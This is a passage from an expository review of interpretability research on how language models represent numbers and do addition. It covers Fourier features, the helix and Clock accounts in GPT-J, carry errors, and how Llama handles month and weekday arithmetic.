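| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

If errors had random sizes, only about one in ten would be a multiple of ten, so these models get the last digit right more reliably than the other digits. This error pattern is the only evidence for the closed models PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. It is hard to judge because the paper gives the percentages without the number of errors.

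Zhou and colleagues concluded that Fourier features probably play a critical role in the closed models too. But a model that adds digit by digit would make the same errors. For example, if it adds the units in 47 + 53, writes the 0 and doesn't carry the 1, it gets 90 instead of 100. Levy and Geva interpreted Llama 3 8B's errors this way. When they had it add four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o (2024) showed similar trends on sums of 20 numbers.

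Carrying mistakes are also common in more recent models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. For Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), 87.9% of the errors fitted one of two patterns. Either the model had shifted one number out of line with the other, or it had made a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. Most were wrong carries, each of which changes the next digit by one and so makes the answer wrong by 10, 100 or a higher power of ten.

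Digit-by-digit addition may itself depend on a rough estimate of size. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B (2025) adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a column's "carry potential" as the total of all the columns to its right, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the carry, 1.

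Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some noise and then rounds it down. A true value of 0.97 could be estimated as 1.02, which would make the model carry a 1 when it should not. As they predicted, errors were concentrated where the carry potential was close to a whole number. A noisy estimate can therefore produce an error of exactly 10 or 100, even in a model that computes each digit separately.

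The split between errors of 10 and errors of 100 would be more informative than the share of errors that are multiples of ten. If a model combines one estimate of the sum's size with the correct last digit, small mistakes in the estimate should mostly produce answers that are off by 10. If it computes each digit separately, it should also make many errors of 100, as Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B. Zhou and colleagues do not report this split for the prompted models.

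Errors in multiplication show how much such patterns vary between models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that wrong products from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This could mean that the model combines a rough estimate of the product's size with a feature of period 2. But Qwen writes one digit per token, so the feature would have to apply to each digit, whereas the wave of period 2 in GPT-2-XL gives the parity of the whole number. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B got the parity right no more often than chance, but they got so few products right that their errors may have been close to guesses.

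## Do language models add by rotating points on circles?

Zhou and colleagues left open how GPT-2-XL combines the residues of two numbers into the residue of their sum. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models do this with the Clock algorithm, which toy networks use to add angles on circles. They have good evidence that the models they studied store numbers on circles and use those circles when adding. The evidence that the models add the angles is much weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find that step.

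Without fine-tuning, GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) 98.0%. Every number and every answer is a single token in all three models. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values together.

### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first passed 360 consecutive numbers through GPT-J and took the residual stream after the first layer. Its Fourier transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at period 2 was missing when they used 361 numbers, possibly because an odd count does not hold a whole number of periods. When they applied PCA, the first component rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. This suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, so they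 kept to numbers below 100.

To capture both the waves and the line, they modelled the activation h(a) for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

The nine columns of the matrix C are directions in the residual stream. One represents the number's size, and the other eight represent the circles. With a single circle, the numbers would form a helix, like the coils of a spring, so the authors call the structure a generalized helix. They chose period 100 partly because slow waves were strong in the data and because people write numbers in base 10.

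To find C at a given layer, the researchers recorded the activation at the first number's token for every value of that number, a. They compressed these activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the nine functions to them by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the original number of dimensions. The fitted helix for 17 depends only on the number 17, so it leaves out everything else the activation contains.

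### Swapping in the fitted helix

For example, when GPT-J is given 60 + 25, Kantamneni and Tegmark replace its activation at "60" with the fitted helix for 17 and measure how much the logit for 42 rises. If the helix contains the information about 17 that the model needs, the rise should be about as large as when they insert the real activation for 17. They average the results over 100 pairs of prompts, using only problems the model can solve.

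They compared the helix with three other fits: the circles without the line, the nine principal components with the most variance, and a ninth-degree polynomial. The polynomial has as many adjustable terms as the helix but no built-in periods, so it tests whether any smooth curve would fit as well. The table gives each fit's best score across layers in GPT-J, for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
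|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation and the polynomial has 37%, so the periodic pattern is not just a smooth curve that looks like waves. The circles alone have 82%. The line adds little here because the circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

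The helix also passed several controls. It still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation at that token. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3 and found that those numbers fell roughly in the right places on the circle, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is weak evidence for a circle, since a smooth line would pass the same test.

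The helix did worse than PCA on three of the other tasks. For division by 5, it did no better than the polynomial, perhaps because the answer depends mostly on the number's size. Solving x − a = 0 only requires copying a, yet the helix had just 68% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that GPT-J's activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix misses.

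The results for *a* modulo 2 give reason to be cautious about the score. A ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, so it can't alternate between odd and even from 0 to 99. It still scored 0.88, close to the real activation's 0.98. This may be because the score measures only the rise in the right answer's logit, so a patch that raised "0" and "1" equally would also score well.

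### How the Clock would add 17 and 25

Under the Clock account, the model adds the two numbers' angles separately on each circle:

| Part of the code | 17 | 25 | Total | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | It is even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It ends in 2 or 7 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | It ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | It ends in 42 |
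| Line | 17 | 25 | 42 | It is close to 42 |

On paper, 7 + 5 makes 12 and we carry the 1. The Clock has no separate carrying step, because the circle of period 100 covers the tens and units together.

Sums in this task go up to 198, and 42 and 142 have the same four angles, so the model also needs the line or a longer wave to tell them apart. GPT-J may have such a wave. Many of the neurons that write the answer raise and lower the scores of candidate numbers with a period of 200, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this separates answers below 100 from those above.

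Adding on the line is easy for a transformer, since attention layers already add vectors together. Circles are harder because adding two points does not add their angles. On the circle of period 10, 17 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 25 is at (−1, 0). Their vector sum, (−1.31, −0.95), points to 216°, halfway between the two numbers. To get to 72°, the model has to multiply coordinates, as in the toy network:

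cos 72° = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin 72° = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

### The proposed steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide the computation into four steps:

1. GPT-J represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. MLPs 14–18 turn them into the helix of the sum, with help from a few heads.
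4. MLPs 19–27 and a few more heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching the 20 most influential of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last token has 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 attend to the two numbers and pass on their helices. Five others, mostly in layers 24–26, send the helix of the sum to the output. The remaining four, in layers 15–18, do some of both.

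To test this division of labour, the researchers replaced each head's output with the fitted helix for its role. They also blocked the five output heads from affecting anything except the final scores. The 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect.

The MLPs have more influence on the answer. Eleven of them, in layers 14, 16–23, 26 and 27, account for 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLPs' outputs increasingly match the helix of the sum, and most of their influence passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the match gets worse, and more of their influence goes directly to the answer's score. The residual stream at the last token changes accordingly. At some layers, the nine-term helix of the sum restores the right answer better than 27 principal components do.

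The most detailed evidence comes from single neurons. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each neuron matters and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With every other neuron fixed at its average, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. They then modelled the input to each of these neurons, before its nonlinear function, as

N(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₃(a + b)

Each f is a line plus four cosine waves, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The full formula uses 27 adjustable numbers to describe a neuron's input on all 10,000 sums. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the neurons did about 75% as well. The terms in a and b are the largest in MLPs 14–18, and the terms in a + b are the largest in later MLPs, which fits the proposed steps.

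### The missing step

A helix for 42 at the last token shows that GPT-J encodes its answer periodically, which could happen with any method of adding. A model that had memorised all 10,000 sums, for example, could look up the answer to 17 + 25 and write its usual code for 42. If that code were a helix, the fit would be just as good and patching would work just as well, because later layers use the code in the same way however it was produced. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless call the sum's helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock.

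The neuron data make pure memorisation less likely. Neurons in the middle layers take in periodic signals from both numbers, and later ones take in periodic signals from the sum. But a neuron that detects "one number ends in 7 and the other in 5" would also have an input that repeats every ten numbers. The formula describes only the input to the nonlinear function, where the waves for a and b are added, while the helix of the sum describes the output of the MLP layers. If GPT-J adds angles, it does so in a step between these two points that neither fit describes.

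Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that computation. They compare themselves to Nanda and colleagues, who also could not explain how the MLP in their toy network multiplied. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni adds that language models probably combine several algorithms.

One alternative to the Clock algorithm is the Pizza algorithm, which uses the average of two points on a circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The test that distinguished the two in toy networks could also work in GPT-J, if researchers can isolate its circle of period 10. In 17 + 22, for example, the last digits lie opposite each other on this circle, so the circle would give no information about the answer under Pizza but would work normally under the Clock.

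The case for the Clock account is weakest for Llama, which is by far the most accurate of the three models. Patching a helix for one of the two numbers works in Llama, as it does in GPT-J, but Kantamneni describes the helix of the sum as a "considerably worse fit" at the last token.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that gated MLPs lead Llama to use other algorithms. That is possible, but the Clock needs multiplication, which is hard for a simple MLP and built into a gated one, so gating should make the Clock easier to learn. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later found neurons in the same Llama model that multiply signals from the two numbers.

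### Why use circles at all?

Adding on a line would be simpler, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well it would work. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, added the positions of two numbers on it, and checked whether the result was closest to the position of the right answer. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.997, but for answers below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

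Because the numbers from 0 to 99 are spread over a long range, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that circles protect the model from this noise, since neighbouring digits are far apart on the circle of period 10.

The experiment shows that this line is too imprecise to use alone, but the experiment compares one line with an entire model. A better test would take the same noisy activations, add them on their circles and measure how much accuracy improves. Even if accuracy improved, the model could be using circles to distinguish digits without using rotation to add them.

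Adding with circles still requires a precise estimate of size. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found that last-layer activations shift gradually toward the next digit as the total of the columns to the right gets closer to causing a carry, which fits their account of carry errors as noise.

GPT-J's mistakes on these sums were again mostly errors of ten. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. A missed carry could explain only the answers that were 10 too small, and only when the last digits add up to at least 10. Sums that require a carry were not significantly more common among these errors than among the other errors, so missed carries cannot explain most of the answers that were 10 too small.

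Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J's errors arise in the last step, where the model turns the helix into an answer. The strongest wave in GPT-J's final scores usually has period 10, so when the answer is 42, the numbers 32 and 52 also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which favours 32 over 52. This explanation would work equally well if GPT-J found the last digit by some other method.

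### Attention or MLPs?

In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, Zhou and colleagues found that attention mainly handles residues and MLPs mainly handle size. But in GPT-J, attention mostly moves the two numbers' codes, and MLPs build the code for the sum, including its residues.

Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. Filtering the fast waves out of the attention outputs lowered GPT-2-XL's accuracy, but that result doesn't show whether a head computes a residue or just copies one. Because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, a head that copied the code for 93 to the last token would also add fast waves to the scores. Filtering would remove those waves, and later layers would lose the last digit of 93.

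The result for MLPs is harder to reconcile. If MLPs in GPT-2-XL computed the residues of the sum, deleting the fast waves from their outputs should have lowered accuracy a lot, but it hardly did. The two models may work differently, since only GPT-2-XL had been fine-tuned on sums. Applying the filters to GPT-J, or the helix patches to GPT-2-XL, would help show whether they do.

### Later tests

Several later studies support the claim about representation. Štefánik and colleagues say their probes of six models corroborate and extend the helix result. They could also read the answer to a sum from earlier layers than previous work had suggested, and they take this as evidence against the gradual refinement that Zhou and colleagues described. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* found that digits form a circular layout in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has one token per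 digit, during three-digit addition.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, linear probes on Llama recovered the sine and cosine of the sum at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix omits periods 20 and 50, which may be one reason it fitted Llama poorly.

Moving these features to the angles for a different sum changed Llama's answer as predicted, so Llama's code for the sum does affect its answers. But the researchers had to make the features ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that the features alone may not fully control what later layers do.

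Researchers disagree about what the 2025 result established. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists it as evidence that language models use an algorithm rather than a collection of heuristics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* counts it among studies that focus on the shape of representations without showing how models implement or use that shape. This criticism is fair about implementation but too harsh about use, because the patching experiments show that GPT-J depends on the helix.

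In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) says that no study of addition has found a representation that researchers can edit to change the intended digit, update the carry correctly and leave the rest of the sum intact. Dalton's own attempt on Olmo 3 7B also failed. Probes could read the carries, but a method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs.

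This criticism applies less directly to the helix, because a model that adds two-digit numbers on a circle of period 100 has no separate carry to update. If GPT-J works this way, replacing the helix for 17 with the one for 14 in 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 39, with both digits right. The patching score is some evidence for this, since it rises with the logit of the whole answer. Reporting how often the patched model outputs 39 would be a stricter test.

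## Do models use modular arithmetic for weekdays and months?

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem, since it asks for 8 + 6 modulo 12. The most detailed study so far found that Llama 3.1 8B (2024) adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. Language models also place the months on a circle, so the model could have used the Clock algorithm instead, starting at August and turning halfway round to February.

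### Circles that turned up in a search

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. On artificial data shaped like a circle, they found that an autoencoder learns many directions spread around the circle, each close to its neighbours. They therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA.

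In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this method produced circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it produced circles for weekdays and months. In the Mistral plots, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

A circle in a plot could still be a combination of simpler features, so Engels and colleagues defined when a two-dimensional feature is irreducible. They call it reducible if some rotation splits it in one of two ways:

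- The two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example.

Real data rarely fit either definition exactly, so they measured how close each feature comes. For independence, they tried 1,000 rotations and recorded the least information that one coordinate gave about the other. For mixtures, they looked for the narrow straight band that contains the largest share of the points.

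Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle do well on both measures. Knowing a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are not independent, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. When Engels and colleagues scored all 1,000 groups in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Since seven separate points can pass these tests, a circle can be irreducible without being continuous.

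### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many answers were right when they considered only the names of days or months as possible answers.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
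| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles but cannot do modular arithmetic with them, so having a circular representation is not enough to do the task. Llama and Mistral failed almost completely when the same problems appeared as explicit modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

In the main experiment, Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the input day at that day's token. They reduced the activations there to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle. They then moved the point on the circle to the position for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. The average is the same for every day, so any information about the new day had to come from the circle.

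In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation for the new day. It usually worked better than patching only the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

A plane taken from the autoencoder worked nearly as well in Mistral, even though the search that produced it had not used these prompts. It also carried over better between layers. A circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, while the autoencoder's plane still worked well there.

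They also moved the point to positions that don't correspond to any day, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle. This is good evidence that the model identifies the input day from its position on the circle.

All these interventions replace one input before the model combines it with the other. A model that looked up "Monday plus two" in a table would respond the same way, so the result is not evidence that the model adds by rotating.

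Engels and colleagues had only indirect evidence about the addition itself. Patching indicated that late MLP layers at the last token compute the answer. At layer 25 of Mistral, the answers formed a clear circle after they subtracted everything that either input could explain on its own. They suggested that the model might use the Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the circle does not show how the model computed the answer, and neither does the helix for sums in GPT-J.

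### Where the month and the number meet

*Arithmetic in the Wild* looked for the addition step in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tested the model on questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and on plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. With offsets of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

Most mistakes came from questions whose answers fall past the end of the cycle. With offsets of up to two cycles, the model got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when the answer fell in a later year. Rotating four months around a circle is no harder from November than from January, so this looks like evidence against rotation.

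It is weak evidence, because how hard the questions are depends on the model or the wording. In the test by Engels and colleagues, 78 of the 144 month questions go past December, and Llama 3 8B got 77 of those right. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, rewording the month question as one about a pregnant woman's due date cut accuracy to 19%.

The stronger evidence comes from distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It addresses a problem with patching single neurons, which is that a network may spread one quantity over several of them. Their example is a tiny network that computes "p and q" with two neurons:

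h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  and  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose p is 0 and q is 1, and we want to change only p. Copying h₁ from a run in which p and q are both 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false" when it should become "true". This fails because neither neuron holds p by itself. If we rotate the axes by 20°, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Copying only the coordinate for p then makes h₁ + h₂ equal 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

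Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Let h₁ and h₂ now stand for the residual stream in two different prompts, and let the columns of R be k perpendicular directions of length 1. The patched activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The patch takes the coordinates along the k directions from the second prompt and everything else from the first. Training adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the patched model gives the answer that the researchers' hypothesis predicts. For example, if the subspace encodes the input month, and the first prompt is "two months after April" and the second is "six months after October", the patched model should answer December, which is two months after October. The score is the share of new prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer.

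*Arithmetic in the Wild* trained separate subspaces for the input, the offset and the answer in each task, with at most 16 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The table shows the scores at the last token, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Input, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
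| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Right after this MLP, the score for the input month falls by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP receives the month and the offset separately and combines them. In plain addition, the two numbers are already harder to separate before the MLP.

High scores from a trained subspace may not reflect the model's usual computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that patching along a direction can change the output by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive.

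In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a related problem with the training objective used here, which rewards a higher probability for the predicted answer. In one of their examples, patching a single trained direction moved the model's output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They recommend comparing the effect of patching a trained direction with that of patching the whole activation, which involves no training.

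In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, replacing the whole activation at the last token in layer 15 changed the offset of a weekday question and nothing else 81% of the time. The answer became available at that token at about layer 18. The evidence for where the addition happens therefore doesn't depend only on trained subspaces.

### Fourteen before February

Layer 18 could still hold the answer as a position on the calendar circle. To test this, the researchers patched between month questions and plain sums. They used the subspaces already trained on each task, so no training had rewarded the model for turning a number into a month.

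They first took the activation from "6 + 8 =" and patched it into month questions. Llama answered "February". Across month questions, patching produced the predicted answer about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. For all three calendar tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

Patching in the other direction, from month questions into plain sums, is more informative. Given the activation for "six months after August", Llama answered 14, which is 8 (for August) plus 6. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made it more likely to name a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September and would be the same point on a 12-month circle, but they produced different numbers.

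The table shows how six and August combine on some of the decimal circles Llama uses for sums, with the calendar circle for comparison.

| Period | Six | August (8) | Total | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 36° |
| 12 (calendar) | 180° | 240° | 420°, or 60° | 60° |

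Adding the angles on the calendar circle gives February directly, but adding them on the circles of period 5, 10 and 20 gives the position of 14. That differs from the position of 2, so the model still has to convert 14 to 2.

The decimal circles may also explain the answers that were 100 too high. The periods found in Llama all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angles. The researchers suggest that the model does not need to represent the hundreds to answer a month question.

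Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. For month questions that the model got wrong, patching into plain addition still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The researchers next used probes trained on plain sums to change the answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so setting the decimal circles to the angles for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. The intended answers became much more likely on average across prompts in all three tasks, again with the features enlarged tenfold. Results varied a lot between prompts. The method mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January".

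They also probed for the calendar circle. The probes found it at the month's own token throughout the model, but could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available.

The failure to find a circle is weaker evidence than the patching results. The probes searched only the five largest principal components, and in Mistral the circle for the answer became visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the inputs. A similar circle could be hidden in layer 18 of Llama, but a calendar circle would not explain how the model distinguishes 9 from 21, which are equal modulo 12.

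### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Most of what the layer-18 MLP contributes comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. To find them, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's output lies in the trained subspace for the sum and kept the neurons above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. All 16 neurons that passed the threshold for months were among the 28 for plain addition, as were all 15 for weekdays and all but one of those for hours.

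The table shows accuracy with these neurons set to zero and with all the other neurons in the layer set to zero instead. The calendar questions have offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in this layer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

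Removing these 28 neurons does much more damage than removing all the others in the layer, which make up more than 99% of it, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. However, the rest of the model still works in both tests, so the 86% result doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Accuracy without them is also still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute. When only these 28 neurons in the layer were active, most of the new errors in plain addition involved large numbers. The threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

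The neurons form six groups, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the group with period 10, for example, each neuron's activity repeats each time the sum increases by 10, and its output changes the circle of period 10. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Setting only these two to zero made the months next to the correct one more likely, so they help the model choose between neighbouring months such as February and March.

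For an activation h, a neuron in one of Llama's gated MLP layers adds to the residual stream

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The gate weights g and the up weights u each extract a signal from the activation. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that pushes negative values close to zero. The vector d sets the direction of the neuron's output.

In some neurons, the gate weights read one operand and the up weights read the other. In one neuron with period 5, the gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the up signal is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two signals, so its output is near zero unless both are present. Both are present when the model calculates the time six hours after 15:00, and the answer, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

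Multiplication is also what the Clock algorithm needs to add angles. On the circle of period 10, August is at 288° and six is at 216°. The cosine of their total is

cos 288° × cos 216° − sin 288° × sin 216° = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

This is the cosine of 144°, the position of 14. An idealised neuron could compute one of the two products, and a second neuron could subtract the other product.

Real neurons are less tidy because SiLU cuts off most negative gate signals. The researchers found that neurons of the same period produce the result together rather than individually. For the problem "four hours after 18:00", they drew each neuron's output as an arrow on the circle for its period and added the arrows. The combined arrows pointed roughly to 22 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. The neurons of period 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

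In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read one operand through the gate weights and the other through the up weights, while the other 11 read both operands through at least one of these sets of weights. In plain addition, all 28 mix the operands, which fits the lower scores for separating the two numbers before layer 18.

This is much closer to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J, because it identifies the neurons and the products. But the researchers did not test whether the Clock formula describes these neurons better than another formula, and earlier work on Clock and Pizza showed that the wrong formula can fit a network's outputs fairly well.

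### How both studies can be right

Engels and colleagues changed the month at its own token, in layers before the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* studied the last token, where the model combines the month with the offset. The circle can therefore identify August while neurons elsewhere add 8 and 6. After the conversion, a circle of months appears again in layers 22 to 25 of Llama, this time for the answer. The circle that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25 of Mistral could have the same origin.

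The two studies disagree about how to interpret the circle. Engels and colleagues call it the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That description is accurate for distinguishing the input months, but in Llama 3.1 8B the numerical sum comes from decimal features.

No one has yet explained how Llama turns 14 into February. It could subtract 12, or it could have learned a separate link from each total to a month. The researchers observed the conversion but left its mechanism for later work. They also did not trace in detail how Llama turns August into 8.

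The weekdays are harder to interpret because they have no fixed numbering. When the researchers patched weekday questions into plain sums, the results came out four higher than they expected, as if Monday were 5. But steering with the probes worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They could not explain the difference, so how the model numbers the days remains unknown. Removing the 28 neurons makes the model worse at weekday questions, so it uses them there too.

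The decimal account also rests on a single model. No one has reported the same patches between sums and months for Mistral 7B, or for Llama 3 8B, which answered questions that cross into a new year almost perfectly. All the questions ask for a later time. Models might use a different method to count backward ("four months before July") or find the gap between two months.

### A ring or seven separate regions?

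If a model added by rotating, positions between two days might represent something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" lay slightly toward Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main results are for Llama. They averaged the activations for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation around this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured how much the model's later activity and output changed.

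Moving the activation by the same amount changed the response little near each day but a lot between two days. The seven stable regions extended inward and outward from the days, like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that models tend to respond weakly to small changes around naturally occurring activations, so these regions suggest that the model has seven separate states.

Part of the pattern could come from the output, since there are seven weekday names to choose from. When Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the possible outputs, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. They acknowledge that low sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of a natural activation, so they also looked for anything that might lie between the days:

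- **Time of day:** Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty:** In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's spoke. As the odds became more even, it moved inward instead of toward the other day.
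- **Ordinary text:** In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the points for each day were widely scattered. But most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shift, seven clear clusters remained.

This is good evidence against interpreting the space between weekdays as time. But Gupta and colleagues looked only at the names of the days. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between two months, so other words may occupy some of the gaps. The months could also be more continuous than the weekdays.

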